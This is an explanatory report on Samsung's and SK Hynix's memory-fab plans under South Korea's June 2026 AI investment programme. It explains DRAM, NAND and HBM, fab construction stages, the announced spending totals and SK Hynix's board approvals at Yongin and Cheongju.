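# Samsung and SK Hynix chip fabs in South Korea's $880 billion AI plan

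## How memory chips are made and how a fab gets built

On 29 June 2026 South Korean President Lee Jae Myung and the chairmen of Samsung Electronics and SK Group announced AI investment of at least 1,350 trillion won (about $880 billion). According to *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants* (Kim, 2026), 800 trillion won of it is for four new memory-chip factories, or fabs, in the country's southwest. Samsung and SK Hynix, SK Group's chipmaker, are to build two each. Neither company gave a completion date, and both announced larger spending at their existing sites on the same day. The number of fabs South Korea is getting depends on what counts as a commitment. SK Hynix plans four fabs at Yongin, south of Seoul, but its board had approved funding for only two of them by August 2026, according to *SK hynix to Invest 54 Trillion Won in Yongin and Cheongju* (Song, 2026).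 One was under construction, and its first production floor is due to open in February 2027.

### DRAM, NAND flash and high-bandwidth memory

DRAM is a computer's fast working memory. It responds in well under a microsecond and loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash is storage memory, used in solid-state drives. It keeps its contents without power and holds far more data than DRAM, but it responds much more slowly and wears out with repeated writing. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of DRAM chips placed right beside an AI processor to feed it data quickly.

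*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives approximate figures for typical parts. The last column is capacity divided by speed.

| Part | Capacity | Read speed | Time to read it all once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM4 stack (the generation that entered commercial shipment in 2026) | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 0.03 seconds |
| One DDR5 module (ordinary server DRAM) | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 1.3 seconds |
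| One flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 17 minutes |

The HBM4 stack in this comparison transfers data 32 times as fast as the DDR5 module because it has 2,048 data lines, while the module has 64. Each line runs at 6.4 gigabits per second in both. An ordinary circuit board has no room for 2,048 lines, so HBM has to sit within millimetres of the processor.

AI systems need this speed because language models write their answers in small pieces called tokens. For every token, *TileLens* (2026) explains, the processor has to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and a cache of the user's conversation so far. The processor does little arithmetic with each number it reads, so the memory's speed limits how fast the model can write. *BOOST* (2026) gives 670 GB of weights for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, plus about 1 GB of cache for each user with a long conversation. R1 uses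 only some of its weights for any one token, but all of them have to be in memory.

Nvidia's current Vera Rubin rack, a cabinet of 72 AI processors, has 20.7 terabytes of HBM4, according to its specifications. Each processor has about 288 GB, in eight stacks of 36 GB. Each stack contains 12 DRAM chips, so the HBM4 in one rack requires nearly 7,000 chips. The rack also has 54 terabytes of LPDDR5X, a low-power form of conventional DRAM.

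NAND flash stores AI models and data too large for DRAM. In a newer use, data centres increasingly save users' conversation caches on solid-state drives so the processor doesn't have to compute them again. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* describes an Nvidia product built for this purpose, and SK Hynix cites the same demand as a reason to build a new NAND fab.

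The three large memory makers are Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron. The two Korean firms together produce about two-thirds of the world's memory chips. In 2026 the three could not meet demand. All of them had shifted capacity from conventional DRAM to HBM, and by September a common 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $48 on contract, up from $8.70 eleven months earlier, according to Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*. Conventional DRAM is now at least as scarce as HBM, partly because AI agents do much of their work on ordinary servers. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that third-quarter DRAM revenue was 369% above a year earlier, while the volume shipped grew only about 4%.

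DRAM prices rose more slowly in the fourth quarter, but the shortage did not ease. Industry sources quoted in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expect leading manufacturers to supply 30% to 50% less DRAM over the next two to three quarters. The drop is probably in what will be left for smaller buyers rather than in total output.

### From blank wafer to finished HBM stack

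Chipmakers divide their work into a front end, which makes circuits on silicon wafers in a fab, and a back end, which packages and tests the chips. SK Hynix says a separate organisation called Package & Test, which has its own plants, runs the company's back end.

A conventional DRAM chip takes about 700 process steps, and HBM adds about 19 more in materials engineering, according to the *HBM* page of Applied Materials, an equipment maker. Some of the extra work happens in the fab, in a sequence that SK Hynix describes in a guide to packaging. After the transistors are in place but before the metal wiring goes on, machines etch deep holes into the silicon, line them with an insulating film and a thin metal barrier, fill them with copper and polish the surface flat. These copper columns, called through-silicon vias, will carry power and signals up and down the stack. The fab then adds the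 wiring and sends the wafer to the packaging plant.

There the back end begins with solder bumps, tiny contact points on the front of the wafer. Workers glue the wafer to a second, carrier wafer to stop it from warping, grind down its back to thin it, and add bumps there too. The chips must be very thin because a finished HBM4 stack may be no more than 775 micrometres tall. Hsu (2025), in *Advancements in HBM Process Technology*, calculates that a stack of 16 chips leaves 20 to 25 micrometres for each chip and about 5 for each gap between them. After thinning, the plant removes the carrier and cuts the wafer into individual chips.

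The bottom chip in the stack, called the base die, passes data between the DRAM above it and the processor outside. It holds control circuits rather than stored data, and from HBM4 onwards it increasingly requires the kind of manufacturing used for processors. According to Hsu's survey of August 2025, Samsung makes its HBM4 base die itself, while SK Hynix buys its base die from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Even a fully equipped SK Hynix fab therefore cannot produce a complete HBM4 stack on its own. Micron still made its own base die at the time of the survey but was due to switch to TSMC for the following version.

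The companies also differ in how they join the layers. Samsung and Micron have mostly used a method that lays a film between chips and presses each layer down at more than 300°C. SK Hynix melts the solder for the whole stack in one pass at a lower temperature, then fills the gaps with a moulding compound. Hsu credits this method with much of SK Hynix's lead in yield, the share of parts that work. Yield matters more for a stack than for a single chip because one bad bond can ruin the whole stack. If 99% of bonds were good, only 89% of stacks with 12 bonds would work, and only 85% of stacks with 16.

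SK Hynix tests each finished stack while it is still part of a wafer, so that faulty stacks don't end up in expensive processor packages, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). In August 2026 the company was producing 12-chip HBM4 stacks and still qualifying the 16-chip version.

Good stacks then usually go to the customer or a packaging contractor such as TSMC, which mounts them next to the processor on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with wiring fine enough for thousands of connections. Stacking, bonding and connecting finished chips is called advanced packaging, and capacity for it can run short even when there is enough DRAM. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that interposer and stacking capacity has repeatedly limited the output of AI processors. A new DRAM fab adds HBM supply only if packaging capacity grows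 with it, so SK Hynix is building a packaging plant called P&T7 in Cheongju.

### The stages of building a fab

A company building on a new site spends the first years acquiring land and permits. At Yongin, SK Hynix had to compensate landowners and check the ground for cultural remains before it could build. It reported in April 2024 that it had finished both tasks and that groundwork was 26% complete. SK chairman Chey Tae-won said in June 2026 that the company had needed nine years to establish its main manufacturing cluster in the province around Seoul. A company that builds next to an existing fab can skip most of this work.

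Power and water connections are built next, or at the same time. A large fab can draw 100 megawatts of electricity, and an average one uses about 10 million gallons (38 million litres) of ultrapure water a day, according to Quartz (2026). A fab building is of no use until these connections are nearly ready. At Yongin, the first-phase power and water supply for the second fab was 99% complete in August 2026, eleven months before the planned start of construction.

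Builders then put up the shell and fit out the cleanroom, the dust-free production floor. The most advanced cleanrooms allow no more than 10 particles of about the size of a virus per cubic metre of air, and the floor must barely vibrate. A large fab opens several cleanrooms in stages. SK Hynix announced in February 2026 that its first Yongin fab will have two shells and six cleanrooms, and that it expects construction to last until the end of 2030. The first of the six cleanrooms is due to open in February 2027.

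The time needed to build a fab varies a good deal by country. Herbert Blaschitz of the construction firm Exyte, whose figures Semiconductor Digest reported in early 2025, put the time from permits and design to the first wafers at 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe. A very large fab in Taiwan took about 20. SK Hynix's schedules are close to the Taiwanese figure, though they cover less of the work. The dates in The Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix to Begin Construction of Phase 2 of Yongin Fab 1* show 24 months from groundwork to first cleanroom for the first Yongin fab. The company's next two fabs are scheduled to take 22 and 23 months from the start of construction. None of these periods includes the years spent on land and utilities.

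A cleanroom is empty when it opens and may need 2,000 machines, each with its own supply of power, gases and water. Some of these machines are hard to get. ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing circuits, sold only 44 extreme-ultraviolet systems in 2024.

After installation, the maker runs trial wafers, and customers test the chips before accepting them. This step, known as qualification, can delay even experienced producers. TrendForce (2024) relayed a Korean press report that Micron and SK Hynix were struggling to pass Nvidia's tests for HBM, mainly because the stack is complex. Volume production starts only after qualification, so SK Hynix's two newest fab projects will do little for the present shortage. TechRepublic's *SK hynix Approves $38 Billion Memory Expansion as AI Demand Strains Supply* (2026) dates their effect to 2029 or later.

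The machines make up 70% to 80% of the total cost of a modern plant, according to Quartz, so the price of a building is a poor guide to the price of a fab. Blaschitz's estimate is similar, at $4 billion to $6 billion for the facility out of more than $20 billion. Korean projects follow the same pattern. In 2024 SK Hynix's board approved 5.3 trillion won (about $3.9 billion) to construct M15X, a DRAM fab in Cheongju, and the company expected to spend more than 20 trillion won there in the long term. In July 2026 the company gave a figure of 80 trillion won (about $52 billion) for M17, a planned NAND fab also in Cheongju (Song, 2026). The board approved 19.1 trillion won (about $13.5 billion) in August. Most of the difference is presumably equipment that the company has yet to order.

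### Grades of commitment

A chipmaker can therefore announce a fab years before it has to pay for most of it. The grades below are ordered from the loosest commitment to the firmest.

| Grade | What exists | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | A speech, press release or stock-exchange notice | The sum, the site, the dates and the number of fabs |
| Nonbinding agreement | A signed memorandum, for example with a government | Either side can withdraw |
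| Board-approved investment | A directors' vote to spend a given sum on a named project, disclosed to investors | The pace of cleanrooms and machines |
| Construction | Crews at work on the site | Later stages and opening dates |
| Production | Chips on sale from the fab | Volume and the mix of products |

Most of what the two companies announced on 29 June 2026 belongs in the first row. Samsung published its figures as a fair disclosure, a Korean stock-exchange notice that gives all investors the same information. Samsung's *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026) covers 2026 to 2040 and warns that its contents are "subject to change". SK Hynix likewise said it would invest in phases and in line with market conditions (Song, 2026, *SK hynix to Invest 1,100 Trillion Won*).

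A board approval is much more specific. When SK Hynix's directors voted another 21.6 trillion won (about $15 billion) for the first Yongin fab in February 2026, the company disclosed the purpose, the start and end dates, and the amount as a share of its equity (29.23%), according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix adds $15 bil. investment to Yongin cluster* (2026). But the vote does not fix how many chips the fab will make. The approved money excludes installing equipment. For the fabs it approved in August, SK Hynix has said it will put up the buildings on schedule but add cleanrooms and machines as customer demand develops.

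Parts of the same fab can also be at different stages of construction. At the first Yongin fab, crews began groundwork for one half in February 2025 and for the other in April 2026, so the two halves will reach production at different times.

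## What Samsung, SK Hynix and the government announced in June 2026

President Lee presented the plans in a televised briefing at the presidential office, alongside the two chairmen and the ministers responsible. The government had grouped them into three "mega-projects": semiconductors, AI data centres, and physical AI, its term for robots and other machines under AI control. The official total was 1,558 trillion won (about $1 trillion), according to *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026). At least 1,350 trillion won of that is to come from companies rather than the state.

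### The government's three projects

Officials call the chip strategy "3S+1F", short for speed, stronghold, spearhead and full support (Caixin Global, *South Korea Bets on Chips and AI in Sweeping Industrial Push*, 2026). "Speed" means finishing fabs near Seoul up to 12 years sooner, according to *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions* (Bae, 2026). "Stronghold" means spreading the industry to other regions. The southwest is to get the four memory fabs, the central Chungcheong region will get 81 trillion won (about $52 billion) of HBM plants, and the southeast will get more suppliers of materials, parts and equipment. "Spearhead" means research on next-generation chips, for which the government has promised more than 30 trillion won (about $19 billion) over 15 years.

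"Full support" covers land, power, water and permits, and it is probably the state's most valuable contribution. The research money comes to about 2 trillion won a year. The government could not have paid for the fabs itself, since 800 trillion won exceeds its annual budget of about 728 trillion. But it can save the companies time. Bae reports that developing an industrial complex has taken more than ten years, and that the government wants a fast-track permit system to cut this by more than half.

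SK Group, the conglomerate GS and the internet company Naver are to spend about 550 trillion won ($357 billion) on the first phase of the data-centre project, for 8.4 gigawatts of capacity. According to Bae, that phase will end in 2029. That is a tight schedule, since construction might not begin until the first half of 2028, according to Reuters. Total spending would pass 1,000 trillion won by about 2035, for 18.4 gigawatts. In physical AI, the government aims to have humanoid robots tailored to ten industries on sale in 2028.

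Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, said the company had to prepare a new production base earlier than planned because investment at its existing ones had sped up. He called Gwangju the leading candidate. Samsung linked this choice to the support it expected from the government on electricity, water, workers and living conditions. SK's chairman did not name a location but said the project would need "vast sites, along with sufficient power, water and skilled workers", according to Kim. An air base in Gwangju has since become the planned site for all four fabs.

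### The pledge to double memory capacity

The government also promised to help double memory production capacity within five years, or by mid-2031. Reports differ on which chips this covers. *Samsung, SK hynix pledge $519 bil. for southwestern chip hub* (Yi, 2026) refers to memory chips in general, while *South Korea unveils massive tech projects* (Yang, 2026) reports a narrower promise, about DRAM, by the trade minister, Kim Jung-kwan.

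SK Hynix has a similar target. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), a draft prospectus for selling shares in the United States, the company says it aims to double its wafer capacity within five years if market conditions allow. Samsung set no capacity target in its notice to investors on the day of the briefing.

Doubling the number of wafers would not necessarily double the amount of memory. Newer manufacturing processes fit more data on each wafer, but HBM needs more wafers and floor space than conventional DRAM for the same capacity. A company that doubled its wafers and used most of the new ones for HBM could end up with much less than double the gigabytes.

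The four southwestern fabs can contribute little to the target, since none has a completion date. Yi links the pledge to faster construction at Yongin and other sites around Seoul, so the doubling depends mostly on fabs not counted in the $880 billion total.

### Reconciling the totals

The $880 billion figure comes from Lee and Choi's Bloomberg article *Samsung, SK prep record spending to sustain South Korea's AI lead*, which reported investments of "at least" 1,350 trillion won, made up of 800 trillion for the four southwestern fabs and 550 trillion for the first phase of data centres. The total leaves out Yongin, Pyeongtaek (Samsung's main chip base) and Cheongju, although the companies expect to do most of their chip spending at sites they already have. Samsung's plan, which includes its Gwangju fabs, runs to the end of 2040, and SK Hynix left the timing of its southwestern spending open.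 The ten-year period given for the $880 billion in The Next Web's *South Korea bets $880bn to win the AI era* (2026) is therefore at best a guess.

The omission makes sense given the government's emphasis on regional investment. Lee has made it a priority to move investment away from the capital, and Bae describes the official plan as 1,500 trillion won for regions outside Greater Seoul. Yongin and Pyeongtaek are in the province around Seoul. Cheongju is farther south, but SK Hynix gave no details of its spending there until 2 July, according to Reuters' *SK Hynix to spend $64 billion on memory chip plants* (2026).

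Several smaller totals also cover only the regional projects. SiliconANGLE's *South Korea launches $584B chip manufacturing initiative with Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) gives 900 trillion won for chips alone. This combines the 800 trillion for the fabs, the 81 trillion for packaging in Chungcheong, and up to 20 trillion from the governments of Gwangju and neighbouring South Jeolla province. The Standard (2026) reported "more than US$576 billion", probably the same sum without the local governments' money.

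The larger totals are based on the companies' own plans. Reuters' figure of $2.1 trillion for Samsung and SK Hynix matches 2,100 trillion won for Samsung's chip business plus 1,100 trillion for SK Hynix. Yang's "nearly 5 quadrillion won", or almost 5,000 trillion, is close to the sum of everything the two conglomerates announced, including batteries, robots and data centres as well as chips. Lee (2026), in *대한민국 3대 메가프로젝트 브리핑*, a summary from Pusan National University, adds 2,655 trillion won for the Samsung group to 2,100 trillion for SK. Financial News' *A staggering 4,700 trillion won* (2026) evidently rounded the same sum down.

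| Published total | What it adds together | Existing chip sites | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 trillion won ($518 billion) | Four southwestern fabs | None | None |
| About 900 trillion won ($584 billion) | The four fabs, packaging in Chungcheong, local government money | Packaging at most | None |
| 1,350 trillion won ($880 billion) | The four fabs and 550 trillion for data centres | None | First phase |
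| 1,558 trillion won (about $1 trillion) | The 1,350 trillion and another 208 trillion for the three projects | Not Yongin or Pyeongtaek | First phase |
| About 3,200 trillion won ($2.1 trillion) | Samsung's chip business and SK Hynix | All | None |
| About 4,755 trillion won ($3.1 trillion) | Everything from the Samsung group and SK Group | All | SK's share, to 2035 |

The 800 trillion won for the southwest is part of every total in the table, so adding any two of them counts it twice.

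Three other published figures are harder to reconcile with the announcements. Before the briefing, the Korean press predicted that the two companies would invest up to 2,000 trillion won over ten years. Fortune (2026) repeated this forecast, which matches none of the final sums. Argus' *S Korea’s Samsung, SK unveil $2.3 trillion chip plans* (2026) adds the Samsung group's 2,655 trillion won to SK Hynix's 1,100 trillion, but not all of that money is for chips, and the total was worth about $2.4 trillion at the day's exchange rate. In mid-July the government expected about 957 trillion won of private investment in the three projects, according to Financial News' *Top-Level Regulatory Exceptions for Semiconductor Mega-Zones* (2026). This is almost 400 trillion less than the fabs and first-phase data centres together, so it cannot include both in full.

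### Samsung's fair disclosure

Samsung scheduled a short stock-exchange notice for 5:10 p.m. on the day of the briefing. The notice is the best source for the company's plan.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | "Domestic investment vision for 2026–2040" |
| Start and end | 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2040 |
| Expected total | About 2,450 trillion won ($1.59 trillion) |
| Chips, within the total | About 2,100 trillion won ($1.36 trillion) |
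| Yongin and existing chip complexes | 1,650 trillion won ($1.07 trillion) |
| Gwangju | 400 trillion won ($259 billion) |
| Consumer devices, displays and other businesses | No separate sum |
| Risk factors | Blank |
| Date of board resolution | Blank |
| Date of next progress report | Blank |

The two chip sites add up to 2,050 trillion won, about 50 trillion less than the chip total. The difference is probably for the HBM plants in the central cities of Cheonan and Onyang, for which Reuters reported 56 trillion won (about $36 billion). Samsung calls the project an "HBM Fab", but its chairman described the two cities as centres for HBM packaging, so these plants will presumably not make DRAM. About 350 trillion won remains for everything other than chips, including a production line for humanoid robots in the city of Gumi.

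The largest entry, 1,650 trillion won, combines the six fabs Samsung plans at Yongin with its existing complexes, including Pyeongtaek, where construction is already under way. Investors therefore can't tell how much would go to any one fab, or how much Samsung would spend even if it never built at Yongin. The entry for Gwangju doesn't give a number of fabs; the figure of two comes from the briefing.

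Some of the money is also not new. The period began six months before the notice, and Samsung had already announced that it would spend more than $70 billion (about 108 trillion won) on capacity and research in 2026, according to Lee and Choi. Spread evenly over 15 years, the plan comes to about 163 trillion won a year, including 140 trillion for chips. Samsung would have to spend well above its 2026 level for most of the period to reach the total.

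Samsung left the line for a board resolution blank, so it reported no directors' vote on the plan. The directors may have approved individual projects within it, particularly at Pyeongtaek, but the 2,450 trillion won total is only a stated plan. Samsung describes it as "a guideline for reference" under current market conditions and did not say when it would next report on progress.

At the briefing, Samsung's chairman spoke of more than 2,600 trillion won. The exact figure was 2,655 trillion won (about $1.72 trillion), 205 trillion more than in the notice, because it covered the whole Samsung group rather than only Samsung Electronics. The group also makes batteries, electronic components and ships, and *Samsung is investing $1.72 trillion to prepare infrastructure for the AI era* (Shaik, 2026) lists all three among the areas for investment. One affiliate, Samsung Electro-Mechanics, plans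 to spend 15 trillion won (about $10 billion) on its Busan plant by 2040 (Busan Metropolitan City, 2026).

The group divided its total differently from the notice. Argus gives 2,030 trillion won for chip clusters including Pyeongtaek and Yongin, and 625 trillion for other areas. The Pusan summary lists 425 trillion for the southwest, 140 trillion for Chungcheong and 60 trillion for the southeast, which add up to the same 625 trillion. Financial News' *Samsung's Lee Jae-yong Says It Is a "Time of Decision"* (2026) reported that the Chungcheong money is for displays, batteries and package substrates as well as HBM.

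The group's 2,030 trillion won is very unlikely to be the same sum as the 2,100 trillion for chips in the notice. The group's figure excludes 425 trillion for the southwest, most of which must be for the Gwangju fabs. If the 2,030 trillion were all for chips, adding the 400 trillion for those fabs would bring Samsung's chip spending to 2,430 trillion, far above the figure in the notice. Perhaps the 2,030 trillion includes money for Samsung's other businesses around Seoul. The 1,650 trillion for existing chip sites and the roughly 350 trillion outside chips add up to about 2,000 trillion, which is close. Samsung has not confirmed this, and the notice is the safer source for the chip total.

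### SK Hynix's 1,100 trillion won plan

The same day, SK Hynix published a 1,100 trillion won (about $713 billion) plan in its online newsroom, with 600 trillion for Yongin, 100 trillion for Cheongju and 400 trillion for the southwest. According to the draft prospectus of 6 July, the Yongin money covers land, four fabs, equipment and related expenses; the Cheongju money is split between a new NAND fab with its equipment (80 trillion) and advanced packaging (20 trillion); and the southwestern money includes land and equipment. These are full costs, much larger than the construction budgets that SK Hynix's board has usually approved.

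The prospectus also sets a less ambitious target for the fourth Yongin fab than the newsroom statement. Song reported that SK Hynix promised in the statement to complete the fab by 2033 instead of 2045, but the prospectus target for 2033 is only the fab's first cleanroom. If the fourth fab has six cleanrooms like the first fab, most of its capacity could arrive after 2033. SK Hynix set no opening date for the southwest.

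SK Hynix also disclosed in the prospectus that its board had approved 31 trillion won (about $20 billion) of the 600 trillion planned for Yongin, or 5%, all of it to build the first fab, excluding its machines. The rest of the Yongin plan required board approval. The plans announced on 29 June also depended on talks with the government, and the company reserved the right to "delay or not implement" some of its spending. The board has approved more since then, but still only a small part of the total.

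SK Hynix will also time its investment according to long-term supply contracts with its customers. In a Korean filing that Reuters covered on 2 July, it named two further risks: major customers might spend less, and choosing and buying sites might take longer than planned. The second risk mainly concerns the southwest, since SK Hynix already owns the land for its new Cheongju fab.

SK Hynix expects to pay for the plan mainly from its operating cash flow. It also expected to raise about $28 billion from the US share sale for general purposes, including new plants. Its policy is to keep capital spending at around 35% of sales, averaged over three years, so a fall in memory prices would slow the plan even without a formal change. In July, the company expected to invest somewhat less than 50 trillion won in 2026 (Song and Choi, 2026, *Investment to Reach the High 40 Trillion Won Range This Year*).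 At that rate, spending 1,100 trillion won would take more than 20 years.

The 1,100 trillion won is all for the three chip sites, though some reports count data centres in it. Yi, for example, wrote that SK's chairman had given this figure for memory fabs and data centres together. SK Group has a separate plan for about 1,000 trillion won of data centres, with 5 gigawatts in a first phase and another 10 by 2035. Argus lists the two sums separately but attributes the group's data-centre plan to SK Hynix as well. SK may not provide all the money for the data centres, as SK Telecom, another group company, said it was considering partners such as global technology companies and foreign investors.

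Together the two plans make up the 2,100 trillion won that some reports give for SK. The Pusan summary treats this as ten years of spending, but SK's chairman said only that the group expected to invest an average of more than 100 trillion won a year in South Korea over the next ten years. At minimum, that comes to just over 1,000 trillion won. The rest would have to come from outside partners, later years or a much faster pace of spending than he described.

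### How much was new

The government had announced large chip plans before. The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, and Transport's *300 trillion won, creating the world's largest 'high-tech system semiconductor cluster'* (2023) describes a March 2023 plan for a cluster near Seoul to make system semiconductors, a category that includes processors but not memory. In January 2024 the previous president, Yoon Suk Yeol, expanded the programme to 622 trillion won (about $470 billion) through 2047, for a belt of sites south of Seoul that included Yongin and Pyeongtaek. In December 2025 Lee's government announced a plan for about 700 trillion won and ten new fabs by 2047, according to Particle.news' *South Korea Unveils 700 Trillion Won Chip Road Map*.

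The June 2026 sums of 1,650 trillion won from Samsung and 600 trillion from SK Hynix for Yongin total 2,250 trillion, 3.6 times the amount in the January 2024 plan for much the same area. The number of fabs grew far less. The ten fabs in the December plan are probably the four SK Hynix fabs and six Samsung fabs already planned at Yongin. The June announcements added the four in the southwest and SK Hynix's NAND fab at Cheongju.

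The total in won must have grown partly because it includes more of each fab's cost. Including decades of equipment can make the total for the same buildings several times larger. SK Group had already estimated the cost of its four Yongin fabs at 600 trillion won in November 2025. If the December total of 700 trillion won had included all of that, only 100 trillion would have been left for Samsung's six fabs, so the government must have used a lower figure for SK Hynix, perhaps one from before the company raised its estimate.

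Little of the money SK Hynix announced for Yongin in June was new. Asia Business Daily reported in November 2025 that SK had raised its estimate to 600 trillion won because of HBM demand and more advanced manufacturing, and that it planned to build all four fabs at a pace that would depend on the market. In June 2026, the sum and the number of fabs were unchanged, but SK had brought the target date for the fourth fab forward by 12 years.

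That leaves at most 500 trillion won of new plans from SK Hynix, with 400 trillion for the southwest and 100 trillion for Cheongju. The Cheongju figure includes some spending planned earlier, because the company had already broken ground on its P&T7 packaging plant there in April. Samsung's 400 trillion won for Gwangju was clearly an addition to the earlier national plans, which had concentrated on the area around Seoul. The notice does not separate new spending from old in the 1,650 trillion won for Samsung's other sites.

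## What SK Hynix's board has approved at Yongin and Cheongju

SK Hynix's board has approved about 92 trillion won of the 1,100 trillion the company announced in June 2026. The money is for two DRAM fabs at Yongin (Y1 and Y2) and, at Cheongju, the M17 NAND fab and the P&T7 packaging plant. A third Cheongju project, the M15X fab, predates the June plan and already makes DRAM for HBM. It is the only one of the five that can add much to supply before the end of 2027.

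| Project | Product | Approved | Construction starts | First cleanroom | Spending period ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M15X, Cheongju | DRAM, mainly for HBM | 5.3 trillion won | April 2024 | October 2025 | Not part of the June plan |
| Y1, Yongin | DRAM | 31 trillion won | February 2025 | February 2027 | December 2030 |
| P&T7, Cheongju | HBM packaging and wafer testing | 7.09 trillion won | April 2026 | Plant due by end of 2027 | December 2032 |
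| M17, Cheongju | NAND flash | 19.1 trillion won | February 2027 | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| Y2, Yongin | DRAM, including HBM | 35.2 trillion won | July 2027 | June 2029 | October 2031 |

### What a board resolution settles

SK Hynix said in June that it would disclose detailed plans and schedules for the two sites after its board had approved them, according to Reuters. It discloses such plans in notices to the Korean stock exchange. The February notice for Y1 set a spending period from 1 March to 31 December 2030, The Korea Times reported. This gives investors an amount and an end date to check the company against, which the June announcement did not.

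The approved amounts can still change. In July 2024 the board approved 9.4 trillion won (about $6.8 billion) for Y1 and its offices, Asia Business Daily reported. Nineteen months later the board more than tripled that sum. It also voted twice on P&T7. According to Financial News' *SK hynix speeds up Cheongju advanced packaging plant* (2026), the company filed a new notice in July because the board had raised the approved amount and moved the schedule forward without changing the plant's total budget.

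A spending period can end years after a plant opens. P&T7's runs until the end of 2032, five years after SK Hynix expects to complete the plant. A fab's first cleanroom also opens long before the last payment. The vote doesn't determine how much of a fab's DRAM will go into HBM.

So far, every revision has increased spending or brought dates forward. This reflects two years of rising memory prices, and the board can presumably also slow a project down by resolution.

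### Y1, the fab under construction

Y1 is the only one of the four planned Yongin fabs that SK Hynix has started to build. Preparing the land was slow, but most of that work was done by April 2024. At that point, SK Hynix planned to start construction in March 2025 and complete the fab in May 2027. Groundwork began a month early, in February 2025, and the first cleanroom is now due three months early, in February 2027.

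The board's second vote approved 21.6 trillion won (about $15 billion) for the rest of the building and five more cleanrooms. Asia Business Daily's *Another 21.6 Trillion Won Poured In* attributes the increase in spending to demand, higher construction costs and larger cleanrooms. SK Hynix enlarged the cleanrooms because the government had raised its floor-area limit for companies with strategic technologies to as much as 1.4 times the usual legal maximum.

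Most fabs have one production floor, but Y1 will have three, stacked on top of each other, according to Han (2026) in *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027*. Each half of the building will therefore have three cleanrooms.

The latest progress figures come from *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다* (이, 2026), a report in a Korean electronics newspaper. At the start of November, the first half of Y1 was 85.58% complete. Builders had finished the frame of the 14-storey structure and were working on the interior, pipes and wiring. The wastewater plant and underground reservoir were more than 99% complete and in testing. The central utility building was about 90% complete and ready to run its cooling towers ahead of the rest.

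The 85.58% covers the building for half of the fab, not the chipmaking machines. In the other half, crews had finished the foundation piles and started on the frame. SK Hynix aims to complete that half in June 2028, but the approved spending continues for another two and a half years, probably because the company will fit out the later cleanrooms one at a time.

SK Hynix will open the first cleanroom in February 2027, install and adjust the machines, and ship the first production wafers in the fourth quarter, eight to ten months after the opening. Some earlier reports had treated the opening as the start of production. Part of Y1 will house Trinity Fab, a test line where suppliers can try out new materials, parts and equipment under production conditions.

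The first Yongin cleanroom could add roughly as much memory output as one M15X fab. SK's chairman said in November 2025 that the finished Yongin cluster would match the output of 24 M15X fabs, TrendForce reported, and the cluster will have 24 cleanrooms if all four of its fabs have six, as Y1 does. The costs are consistent with this estimate, since Y1's 31 trillion won comes to 5.2 trillion per cleanroom and the board approved 5.3 trillion to build M15X.

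The February opening will therefore give SK Hynix roughly the equivalent of another M15X. M15X took about 14 months to reach full capacity after its cleanroom opened. At the same pace, the first floor of Y1 would reach full capacity in spring 2028.

### Y2 and the plan to finish Yongin by 2033

On 7 August the board approved 35.2 trillion won (about $25 billion) for Y2, the second Yongin fab. Y2 will have a total floor area of about 1.13 million square metres, according to The Investor, and will make HBM and other new types of DRAM. Reuters called it the second phase of SK Hynix's Yongin plant, which is easy to confuse with the second half of Y1, but Y2 is a separate building. Construction will not start until July 2027.

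Besides the fab itself, the money covers staff facilities, a research and development centre, water treatment, utility tunnels, substations and warehouses, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giants Race Ahead* (2026). Some of these may also serve the later fabs, in which case the sum overstates the cost of Y2 alone.

SK Hynix's June 2029 target is for Y2's first cleanroom. If Y2 takes as long as Y1 to get from its first cleanroom to its first production wafers, it will begin shipping between February and April 2030. This matters when comparing the fab with forecasts of the memory shortage, since the market could be very different a year later.

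SK Hynix aims to finish all four Yongin fabs by 2033 instead of 2045, but its board has not yet approved two of them, Y3 and Y4. Those two also need utilities that the site doesn't yet have. The first phase of power and water supply, which is nearly complete, is enough for the cluster through Y2, according to *SK하이닉스, 용인 Y2·청주 M17에 54조원 투자* (권, 2026).

Whether 2033 is realistic depends on what "finish" means. SK Hynix expects Y1 to take almost six years, from the first groundwork to the end of the approved spending. Y2's budget covers a little over four years from the start of construction. To complete Y4 by the end of 2033 on either timetable, the company would have to break ground between early 2028 and autumn 2029, while still building the first two fabs and presumably the third.

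SK Hynix's US share prospectus sets a much easier target, which is to open only the first cleanroom of the fourth fab (Y4) by 2033. At the pace planned for Y2, construction of Y4 could start as late as January 2032, and much of the spending would come after 2033. That would also explain why *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026) describes the 1,100 trillion won as spending "over the coming decades".

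The estimated cost of the cluster has changed far more than the number of fabs. In April 2024, SK Hynix planned to spend about 120 trillion won at Yongin, a fifth of the current estimate.

### M17, the new NAND fab

In the August vote, the board also approved 19.1 trillion won (about $13.5 billion) for M17. The fab will have a floor area of about 681,000 square metres, three-fifths that of Y2. Work on M17 will start five months earlier than on Y2, and its first cleanroom will open six months earlier.

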